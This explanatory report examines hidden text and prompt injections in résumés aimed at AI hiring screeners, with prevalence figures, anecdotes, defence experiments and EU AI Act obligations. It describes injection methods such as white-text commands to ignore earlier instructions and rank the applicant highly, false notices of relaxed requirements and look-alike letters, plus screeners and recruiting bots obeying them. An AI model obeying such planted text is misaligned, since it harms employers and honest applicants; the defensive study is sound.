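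Hidden keywords are older than screening by language models. Zhang and colleagues found them in résumés from 2019, when applicants would have been trying to fool a keyword search. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) described the "white font" trick as an old loophole that applicants had revived. Commands may be a growing share of hidden text. They appear in 0.11 percent of the résumés from the matching product, which all date from mid-2024 or later, and in 0.04 percent of those from the tracking systems, which go back further. But the two sets come from different sources, so the gap may not reflect a change over time.

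No single group of applicants accounts for the practice. In both sets, people with a master's degree had slightly higher rates than people with only a bachelor's degree. People with doctorates had the lowest rate, but only 12 of their résumés were flagged. Technology had the most cases because it had so many applicants; its rate was close to average. Greenhouse, the recruitment software company, told Dodds that tricks were more common than usual in applications for technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity jobs.

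### Is hidden text becoming more common?

In data from Zhang and colleagues, the share of résumés with hidden text rose and then fell. In the tracking systems, it stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and was back down to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5 percent in mid-2024 to about 1.0 percent in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the share has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years".

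Chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise and fall. If the résumés from the tracking systems are spread evenly over the period, each half-year contains about 8,700. Allowing for sampling error, the late-2025 rate would then be somewhere between 0.5 and 0.85 percent, and each 2024 rate between about 1.0 and 1.4 percent. The monthly figures from the matching product are much less reliable. With about 5,000 résumés a month and a true rate of 1 percent, the measured rate would often vary between 0.7 and 1.3 percent.

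Kingery reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025", which seems to contradict a falling rate. The dates match those of the matching product, for which Zhang and colleagues estimated monthly totals by multiplying the rate by the number of résumés received. If the total rose sevenfold while the rate fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent, the number of résumés must have grown by a factor of

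7 × 1.5 / 1.0 = 10.5

So the number of cases rose because the product handled more applications, even though a typical applicant in late 2025 was less likely to hide text than one in mid-2024. The extra cases still mean more work for whoever checks them.

The researchers suggest that the 2024 rise came from publicity about prompt injection and that applicants later grew cautious as employers learned to look for it. They didn't test either explanation. The decline could also have occurred because applicants found ways to hide text that the detector misses. The law firm Mintz (2026) cites the 1 percent as a sign that such tactics are "not yet widespread", while the Duke press release describes a trend that is accelerating quickly.

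### Why do other figures run from 1 to 41 percent?

The highest figure comes from a survey in Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), where 41 percent of 1,200 American jobseekers admitted to using prompt injections. The company describes these as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters. Of those who hadn't used them, 52 percent said they were considering it.

Greenhouse estimates that only 1 percent of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. The company gave that figure to The New York Times, whose October 2025 article The Star republished as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

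The survey counts people who have ever done it and the estimate counts résumés, so both could be true. If 41 percent of jobseekers produce 1 percent of résumés with hidden text, and they apply for as many jobs as everyone else, each of them hides text in

1% / 41% = 2.4%

of their applications, or about 1 in 41. That is hard to believe, because people usually send the same file to many employers. It is more likely that some of those surveyed understood the question loosely and said yes because they had copied keywords from an advertisement or had a chatbot write their résumé. In the same survey, 36 percent said they had used AI to change their appearance, voice or background in a video interview. Greenhouse's announcement gives neither the wording of the questions nor the way it found its respondents.

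Greenhouse also reports that 22 percent of American hiring managers have caught an applicant hiding a prompt in a résumé. This fits quite well with hidden prompts being rare. If 1 percent of résumés contained one and managers noticed every case, a manager who read just 25 résumés would have a 22 percent chance of finding at least one. Most managers have presumably read many more, so either they overlook nearly all hidden prompts or, as the hireEZ data suggest, far fewer than 1 percent of résumés contain one.

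ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10 percent of those it scans with AI, according to an estimate from Leaming quoted in The Star. But Leaming told Dodds that the 10 percent applied to résumés scanned by a new system called Sophie, and that the share across all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage".

Part of the gap may arise because ManpowerGroup seems to count any hidden text, whereas Zhang and colleagues discarded text that looked accidental. About 2 percent of their résumés had suspicious passages before GPT-5 judged the intent, so this difference might double a figure but could hardly multiply it by ten. A staffing company also receives many résumés through agencies and résumé services, which might add keywords to every file they handle. ManpowerGroup gave no error rate for its detector in either article, so false alarms could also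 explain much of the gap.

| Unit counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés with deliberately hidden text, hireEZ | 1.0%, or 0.9% without false alarms | Zhang and colleagues |
| Résumés with a hidden command, hireEZ | 0.07% | Calculated from Zhang and colleagues |
| Résumés with a "trick", Greenhouse | 1% | The Star |
| Résumés with hidden text, among those ManpowerGroup scans with AI | About 10% | The Star |
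| American jobseekers who say they have used prompt injections | 41% | Greenhouse |
| American hiring managers who say they have caught a hidden prompt | 22% | Greenhouse |

Greenhouse's 1 percent may not independently support the hireEZ figure, because the agreement could be a coincidence. Greenhouse told Dodds that its count covers "resume hacks" including AI prompts, which could include tricks that Zhang and colleagues did not count. All three companies also sell services to employers who worry about manipulated applications.

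Business Insider's article of September 2026 describes individual employers. Paul Lee, head of the captioning company InnoCaption, found an application with about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background while reading several hundred applications for a legal and compliance job. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* reports that the text told AI systems to ignore earlier commands and class the applicant as highly qualified. 김 reports that Zerolook, a flight-search company in Zurich, received about 350 résumés for two engineering jobs, checked a fifth of them with an AI tool and found one hidden command. That is one in about 70, or 1.4 percent, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anything from less than 0.1 to nearly 8 percent.

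### Does hidden text win interviews?

The hireEZ study doesn't show whether hidden text works, because it had no hiring outcomes and the researchers avoided live tests so as not to harm applicants or disrupt the product. Kingery quotes Neil Gong, another of the researchers, as saying that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study contains no evidence for that.

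The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the most detailed account, a recent graduate told The New York Times that she had applied for roughly 60 psychology jobs with her normal résumé and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts that ChatGPT had helped her write, applied for roughly 30 jobs, and got six interviews. A medical business hired her.

Her interview rate rose from under 2 percent to 20 percent. If seven interviews fall at random among 90 applications, the chance that at least six come from the last 30 is about 0.5 percent. That makes luck an unlikely explanation for a randomly chosen applicant, but reporters and social media users don't choose their examples at random. If 1,000 applicants each got seven interviews from 90 applications, and their hidden text did nothing, about five would still see an improvement this large. The two batches of applications may also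 have differed in the kind of job, the season or the visible part of the résumé.

Other stories also leave it unclear whether the instructions led to the interviews. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, added instructions to a résumé, uploaded it to the job site Indeed and received five invitations to interviews within days, but uploading a résumé to a large job site may bring invitations by itself. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes a Reddit user who had got nowhere for months, then hid instructions and landed an interview in less than 24 hours. The blog answers "Who knows" to the question of whether the prompt caused it.

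Some hidden text appears to reach a working model. ManpowerGroup told The New York Times that a few prompts get past its checks and are found only later. Dodds mentions people who say they used hidden instructions to make recruiting bots write to them in capital-letter poetry or send them a recipe for flan. If these accounts are true, the bots followed the instructions. But those bots write to potential candidates rather than rank applicants, so the accounts don't show that hidden text helps anyone get an interview.

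Recruitment experts are mostly sceptical. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds he couldn't think of a legitimate tracking system on which the trick would work. He argues that modern systems look for evidence of particular skills, so an effective prompt would require detailed knowledge of the employer's criteria, and an applicant who had that knowledge could tailor the résumé instead. Laboratory results count against part of this argument, since Baxi and colleagues raised applicants' ranks with a one-sentence command that made no use of the criteria. But they didn't test the commercial products Peditto is talking about.

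Even if hidden text sways the model, it may not help the applicant. Julia Toothacre, a career strategist, told Dodds that many recruiters rely more on knockout questions, which hidden text can't affect. Nathalia Aryani, who directs human resources at a property management company, told Business Insider that recruiters often read applications in batches and stop once they have enough good candidates. If the batches follow the order of arrival, applying early may help more than a high score. According to the Duke press release, a person makes all the final screening decisions at hireEZ.

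Leaming thinks the odds of success were "okay" around 2023 and are now "incredibly slim". ManpowerGroup probably knows how often it finds hidden text, but it can't count the cases it misses. Neither Leaming nor the other experts gave figures on what happened to the applicants.

### What happens to applicants who are caught?

Some employers reject applicants who hide text in their résumés. Natalie Park, who recruits for the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and turns those candidates down, according to The Star. At least one recruiter rejected Razak after discovering the prompt. Zerolook went further and blocked its applicant from applying again, although the person had relevant experience.

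Other recruiters are more relaxed. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found a command in white text only because he had changed the résumé's font to black. He phoned the applicant, Tom Oliver, and described the conversation as a bit of an apology and a bit of a laugh. Taylor said some managers see the trick as a stroke of genius and others see it as deceit. Oliver, who got the idea from TikTok, didn't get the job, but The New York Times doesn't link that to the hidden text. Leaming declined to call the practice malicious.

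Recruiters can also find hidden text without looking for it. Peditto says that tracking systems usually display all of a résumé's text, including what the applicant tried to hide, so the hidden text may be most visible to the person who decides whom to interview. According to Peditto, a good candidate who hides text has probably missed out on an interview, while a weak one has little to lose.

Nobody has counted how often employers notice hidden text or what they do about it, and the known cases are a skewed sample. Recruiters describe the applicants they caught, but applicants whose hidden text worked have reason to keep quiet. The graduate who got the job in the medical business asked The New York Times not to name her because her employer doesn't know. Applicants rejected over hidden text may never learn why, since many companies send only a standard refusal or don't reply.

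### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could send employers matched pairs of applications. Each pair would describe two invented, equally qualified applicants, and a random draw would decide which of the two résumés contained hidden text. The effect would be

effect = share invited to interview with hidden text − share invited without it

This measure includes the penalty for being caught, because an employer who rejects the applicant for cheating lowers the first share. Half the pairs could test hidden skills and the other half a hidden command. Each employer should receive only one altered résumé, since Baxi and colleagues found that the advantage fades as more applicants in the same pool alter their résumés.

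Studies of discrimination already work this way on a large scale. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), researchers sent 36,880 randomly generated applications to 9,220 job advertisements and recorded which ones employers answered. The same number of applications would make 9,220 pairs for each kind of hidden text. With n pairs and a normal interview rate of p, the smallest effect that such a test would reliably detect is about

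2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

The freelancers in Cui and colleagues' study got callbacks for 7.37 percent of their applications. At that rate, the test could detect a change of about 1.1 percentage points, which would be enough to confirm or rule out an increase as large as the graduate described, but not a small effect. The AI tool in that study appeared to add only 0.38 points, and detecting a change that size would take about 75,000 pairs.

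The result would be an average over all employers, including those that don't rank applications automatically. If hidden text added 5 points at one employer in five and nothing elsewhere, the average effect would be 1 point, just too small to detect reliably. The researchers would need to find out which employers use a screener, perhaps from the application site, and analyse those separately. They would also have to justify taking up recruiters' time with fictitious applicants.

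A recruitment software company could test hidden text on real rather than invented applicants. It already receives résumés with hidden text, so it could remove the text from a random half before its software scores them, then count the interviews in each group. Recruiters wouldn't know which résumés had been changed. If ManpowerGroup did this with the 100,000 résumés it flags each year, and the interview rate were again about 7 percent, it could detect an effect of 0.5 percentage points. However, any hidden text left in place might push an honest applicant down the list.

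As a cheaper first step that puts nobody's application at risk, hireEZ could use an offline copy of its matching software to score each of the 2,030 flagged résumés against the job the person applied for, once as submitted and once without the hidden text. This would show how many applicants the hidden text moved up a commercial product's rankings, and how far. Learning whether a higher ranking led to an interview would still require the employers' records.

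## Which defences work, and whom do they wrongly flag?

Most defences stop one kind of manipulation and miss the others, and nearly all also penalise some people who manipulated nothing. Restoring altered spelling doesn't reveal code words, and telling a model to ignore commands in a résumé doesn't help it detect invented skills. When Mu and colleagues combined two defences for a résumé screener, planted text succeeded 62 percent less often, but the screener also accepted 42 percent fewer applicants who had planted nothing.

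### Misses and false alarms

The simplest response to evasion is to lower the filter's threshold. Suppose the board-game forum receives 1,000 posts, of which 50 express contempt for chess players and 950 are harmless. These invented numbers show what three thresholds would do:

| Threshold | Contemptuous posts caught | Contemptuous posts missed | Harmless posts hidden | Harmless share of all hidden posts |
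|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 35 | 15 | 57 | 62% |
| 0.50 | 45 | 5 | 190 | 81% |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 catches ten more contemptuous posts but hides 133 more harmless ones. It still misses the post about people who push little wooden horses around, which scored 0.41. At 0.70, the filter hides only 6 percent of harmless posts, but they make up most of what it hides because they are much more common than contemptuous ones.

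Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the forum needs a filter that separates contempt from harmless talk more accurately.

### Restoring altered spelling

Spelling normalisation deletes invisible characters from a text and replaces look-alike symbols with ordinary letters before the classifier scores it. If it turns "du11" back into "dull", the score of "Chess players are du11" rises from 0.45 to 0.82, and the forum's filter hides the post again. Barach also deletes invisible characters from résumés and converts look-alike letters from other alphabets into Latin ones.

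Normalisation works well when an altered word has only one likely original. It is less reliable when a misspelling could stand for several words, and it can't help with synonyms, code words or paraphrases, because these contain no misspelling to correct.

It can also create an insult where there was none. Some people write "h8" for "hate", but on a chess forum h8 is a corner square. Some invisible characters are part of normal writing. Persian spelling uses one inside ordinary words, and text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with English may contain invisible marks that control its direction. Barach's detector reports both kinds as possible signs of manipulation, so a system that relied on it could penalise people for the language they write in.

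### Training on attempts to fool the filter

In the 2018 experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues, adversarial training often restored much of the lost performance, but only against the kind of alteration the model had trained on.

Developers can cover more kinds of adversarial text by collecting examples in rounds, as in the DynaHate dataset. People write texts that the current model gets wrong, both hateful ones that it passes and harmless ones that it flags. The developers add these to the training data, retrain the model and ask people to fool the new version, so each round targets the remaining weaknesses. The harmless examples matter because a model trained only on disguised hate may learn to treat every odd spelling or group name as hateful. The DynaHate texts are so hard to classify that Twitch's AutoMod couldn't tell the hateful ones from the harmless ones at all.

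Even many rounds of training can't prepare a detector for code words that nobody has invented yet. The available results also don't show that this method produces an unusually good detector. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the 2026 replication, tested LFTW, a detector from the DynaHate project. LFTW's F1 score was 0.82 on machine-written texts, the same as Perspective's, and 0.55 on posts by people, where Perspective scored 0.48 and TweetHate 0.66. Neither HateBench study used its rewording attacks on LFTW, so neither shows whether training in rounds made LFTW harder to fool.

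### Language models with a written policy

A platform can also have a language model check posts against a written definition of hate speech. Moderators can then change the rule by editing the definition, without relabelling thousands of posts.

The Potsdam team tried this with GPT-5-mini. The prompt contained the United Nations definition of hate speech, a reminder that swearing doesn't necessarily qualify, and examples of each possible answer. The team compared the model's answers with human labels for the 7,838 texts in the original HateBench collection. The table shows error rates for GPT-5-mini and four other detectors, calculated from the team's results.

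| Detector | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with a written definition | 8% | 18% |
| Perspective | 13% | 23% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 15% | 16% |
| LFTW | 16% | 19% |
| TweetHate | 18% | 11% |

GPT-5-mini missed the fewest hateful texts but wrongly flagged 748 of the 4,197 harmless ones. TweetHate wrongly flagged fewer harmless texts but missed more than twice as many hateful ones. The comparison somewhat favours the other four detectors, because they used thresholds chosen to give the best F1 scores on these same texts.

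GPT-5-mini's accuracy also depended on which group a text was about. Its F1 score was roughly 0.96 for texts about Christians and Mormons, but 0.75 for those about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people. The team doesn't report whether the lower scores came from missed hate or from false alarms.

A model can apply a policy only to a meaning it recognises. The models Jian and colleagues tested had written instructions, yet they missed 38 percent of the disguised posts even before any further rewriting. A platform could add known code words to its policy, but any new code word would work until somebody explained it to the moderators. A policy also can't supply missing context, such as whether the writer is quoting an insult to object to it.

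### Harmless texts about gay people

The most striking false alarms in the Potsdam study were on texts about gay people. At the thresholds the team used, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 85 percent of its flags were wrong. In one of these harmless texts, the writer called gay people awesome and was glad to be gay. All but one of the detectors had similar trouble with texts about gay people.

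The team blames its thresholds, because the problem disappeared when it repeated the analysis with the original study's results. But its threshold for Perspective was fairly close to the original one, and several of the other affected detectors perform almost equally well over a wide range of thresholds. It is also hard to explain how Perspective supposedly flagged 595 texts about gay people, when the original collection averages about 230 texts per group and the team's new collection has only 314 about gay people. A mistake in matching texts or labels to the group might explain the result better, so the 508 false alarms don't reliably show how often Perspective makes this error.

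The tests of AutoMod and the five commercial services provide better evidence of the problem. These tools often flagged harmless sentences that mentioned such groups. Members of a group have more reason than most people to mention it, so a platform that lowers its threshold to catch more disguised hate is likely to hide more posts by the people it wants to protect.

### Why injection detectors fail on résumés

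Employers could check résumés for hidden text with a general-purpose prompt-injection detector. Zhang and colleagues tested three of these detectors on 10,000 résumés from hireEZ, 100 of which contained hidden text. The table gives the results as numbers of résumés, calculated from the percentages they report.

| Detector | Method | Found, out of 100 | Wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
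| PromptGuard | A classifier trained on known attacks | 5 | 6 |
| PromptArmor | A reasoning model that checks the text for planted instructions | 7 | 5 |
| DataSentinel | A language model trained to be especially sensitive to planted instructions | 87 | More than 9,000 |

DataSentinel found 87 percent of the cases only because it flagged nearly every résumé. Its precision was 0.9 percent, slightly below the 1 percent expected from choosing résumés at random.

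PromptGuard and PromptArmor flagged few honest applicants but missed almost all the hidden text, mainly because they look for commands. If the 100 cases were typical of that hireEZ product, only about ten contained a command, so PromptArmor may have found most of those. The rest mostly contained hidden skills and other keywords, which look like visible ones once software has extracted the text. Résumés are also long, so a short planted passage is easy to miss.

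Comparing the visible page with the extracted text reveals words that are in the file but not on the page. A detector can flag these words whether they are part of a command or a list of skills. About 93 percent of the flags from the hireEZ detector that makes this comparison were correct.

However, the test of the three general-purpose detectors can't show how much better the comparison is at finding cases. Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 positive examples from résumés that both of their own detectors had flagged, and the 9,900 negative examples from résumés that both had cleared. Their own detectors would therefore have scored perfectly on this test.

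Zhang and colleagues suggest checking long résumés one page or section at a time, and stopping when something looks suspicious, to make the comparison faster and more reliable. hireEZ has since added both of their detectors to its production systems.

### Innocent hidden text

An honest applicant can lose an interview when a detector wrongly flags their résumé. The faster hireEZ detector wrongly flagged about 280 applicants, if the error rate found in the hand checks holds for everyone it flagged.

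Some of these false alarms came from decorative text and unusual headers or footers in templates, and others from watermarks left by document-conversion software. Scanned résumés can also trigger false alarms, because scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make the document searchable. A rule against all invisible text would flag such a résumé, but comparing the invisible text with the visible page would show that the words match.

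Barach expects such errors to affect some applicants more than others, because formatting depends on the tools and templates available to them. Barach's ResumeShield flagged none of the 32 clean, synthetic résumés in its test. With so few résumés, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9 percent, and results may differ on real résumés.

An employer can avoid many of these mistakes by removing hidden text instead of punishing applicants for it. If the screener receives only the words that appear on the page, hidden keywords and stray watermarks can't affect the result, and nobody has to decide what the applicant intended. ResumeShield cleans every résumé this way and reports suspicious passages separately. Barach recommends sending these reports to a person, with the evidence attached, and not using them to reject anyone automatically.

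### Warning or retraining the screener

Mu and colleagues tried to make the screening model more resistant, apparently using Qwen3 8B without reasoning. In one defence, they added an instruction to the prompt to classify anyone who tried to cheat as "not a match".

The other defence was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The researchers took 10,000 examples from a general collection of conversations and inserted an unrelated request into each, such as one to list smartphone features in a text about aircraft parts. They trained the model to point out the inserted request and not carry it out. The examples included no résumés, so the model had to apply its training to a new kind of document.

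To check for wrongful rejections, the researchers also ran each defence on candidates who had planted nothing. "Accepted" in the table means the model rated the candidate a potential or strong match.

| Defence | Planted text succeeded | Fall in success | Honest candidates accepted | Rise in wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 46.2% | – |
| Warning | 32.1% | 10.1 points | 33.7% | 12.5 points |
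| Fine-tuning | 26.8% | 15.4 points | 35.9% | 10.4 points |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.3 points | 26.8% | 19.4 points |

The warning cut acceptances of honest candidates by 27 percent, more than the 24 percent by which it cut successful manipulation. Fine-tuning did better, cutting successful manipulation by 36 percent and acceptances of honest candidates by 22 percent. Using both stopped the most manipulation, but led the model to reject about four in ten of the honest candidates it would otherwise have accepted.

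Some of these rejections may have been correct. Mu and colleagues count a rejection as wrongful if the undefended model had accepted the same person, but that model also makes mistakes, and their human raters often disagreed about who was a match. Still, a defence against cheating shouldn't change the decision about someone who hasn't cheated. The rise in rejections also suggests that the defences made the model stricter with everyone, which could partly explain why fewer manipulation attempts succeeded.

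The warning's effect depended on what the applicant had planted. It cut the success rate of invented experience from 41 to 21 percent, but barely affected false notices that the employer had relaxed its requirements, which succeeded 80.9 percent of the time without it and 80.7 percent with it. Perhaps the model took these notices for genuine information from the employer. Fine-tuning lowered their success rate to 55 percent, and both defences together to 41 percent.

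The warning worked better on some other models. On GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of false requirements from 97.5 to 44.2 percent and that of a direct instruction from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. But on GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, invented experience still succeeded 86 percent of the time. Mu and colleagues don't report wrongful rejections for these models, so the warning may have increased them on GPT-4o-mini too.

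### Marking the résumé as data

A screening prompt contains the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé. If the software simply joins them, the model has no clear sign of where the instructions end. Barach released ResumeShield in September 2026 to compare two ways to handle this.

One defence is to filter the résumé. ResumeShield removes text that the page doesn't display, normalises unusual characters and blanks out phrases that look like commands to the screener. The other defence is to put the résumé between markers and tell the model, in the employer's part of the prompt, that everything between them is data that it must never obey. The software also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't end the protected section early.

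Barach tested these defences on 72 synthetic résumés with planted commands, eight for each of nine ways of delivering them. Half of the commands used wording that was new to the filter.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% |
| Blanking out known commands | 44 | 61.1% |
| Removing text that the page doesn't display | 24 | 33.3% |
| All the filters | 12 | 16.7% |
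| Marking the résumé as data, without filters | 0 | 0% |
| Everything | 0 | 0% |

The test's design explains the filters' results. Removing text that isn't displayed stops six of the nine methods completely. The other three methods, used in 24 résumés, put the command in plain view, break it up with invisible characters or spell it with look-alike letters. Of those 24 commands, the remaining filters stop the 12 with familiar wording and miss the 12 with new wording.

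The perfect score for marking the résumé as data is also partly a result of the test's design, because Barach's simulated screener had a rule to ignore any command inside the markers. Barach acknowledges that a real model would follow that rule only some of the time, but argues that the defences should still rank in the same order, with marking ahead of filtering.

Even the ranking of these defences is uncertain, because if a real model obeyed 30 percent of the commands inside the markers, marking alone would let more attacks succeed than the 16.7 percent that succeed despite the filters. Tests on real models are more encouraging. Marking résumés as untrusted worked well on most of the models Roy and colleagues tried, but an employer would still have to test the one it uses.

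ResumeShield's detector, which reports suspicious passages, found 68 of the 72 commands. The four it missed were all newly worded and in plain view. New wording can get past a detector that looks for known phrases, but hiding the text sets off one that looks for concealment, so an applicant who wants to avoid both has to leave the command where a recruiter can read it.

Cleaning and checking a short résumé took less than half a millisecond, so an employer could easily do this for every application, not just suspicious ones. But the current version of the defence can't process PDF or Word files, and the résumés Zhang and colleagues studied were PDFs.

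### False skills

Marking a résumé as data does not protect against false skills, because they contain no command for the model to ignore. If a bakery applicant who can't decorate a cake lists cake decorating as a skill, the model is supposed to count it. The employer can remove false skills in hidden text by giving the model only the visible text, but has to check whether visible claims are true, for example by asking for a reference or having the applicant decorate a cake.

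Flanagan (2026), in *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary*, argues that employers should stop looking for ever better detectors of hidden text and make the real decision in structured interviews, where trained interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and apply the same criteria. Flanagan writes for SocialTalent, which works with hiring teams and so has a commercial interest in this advice. The basic point is sound, since hidden text in a résumé can't help a candidate answer an interviewer's questions.

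But interviews don't help applicants who miss the shortlist because someone else lied. Suppose the bakery interviews three people, and a false skill moves an applicant from fourth place to third. The interviewer may discover the lie, but the honest applicant who dropped to fourth doesn't get an interview. Checking important claims before making the shortlist would protect that person better, though it would take more work than checking only the finalists.

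### What does EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to protect recruitment software against manipulated inputs. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs as an example of a high-risk use, a category with stricter rules. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their results by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model go wrong. A hidden command in a résumé seems to fit that description well, but a false but visible claim to a skill fits it less clearly, because the model may be working correctly on untrue information.

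The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no particular defence. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a company would have to justify its choice. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include moderating social media posts, so this duty doesn't cover an ordinary hate-speech filter.

The duty was due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, since the new date is fixed and doesn't depend on when technical standards are ready. A system on the market before that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards,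 so an employer could still be using an older screener in 2028 that the duty doesn't cover.
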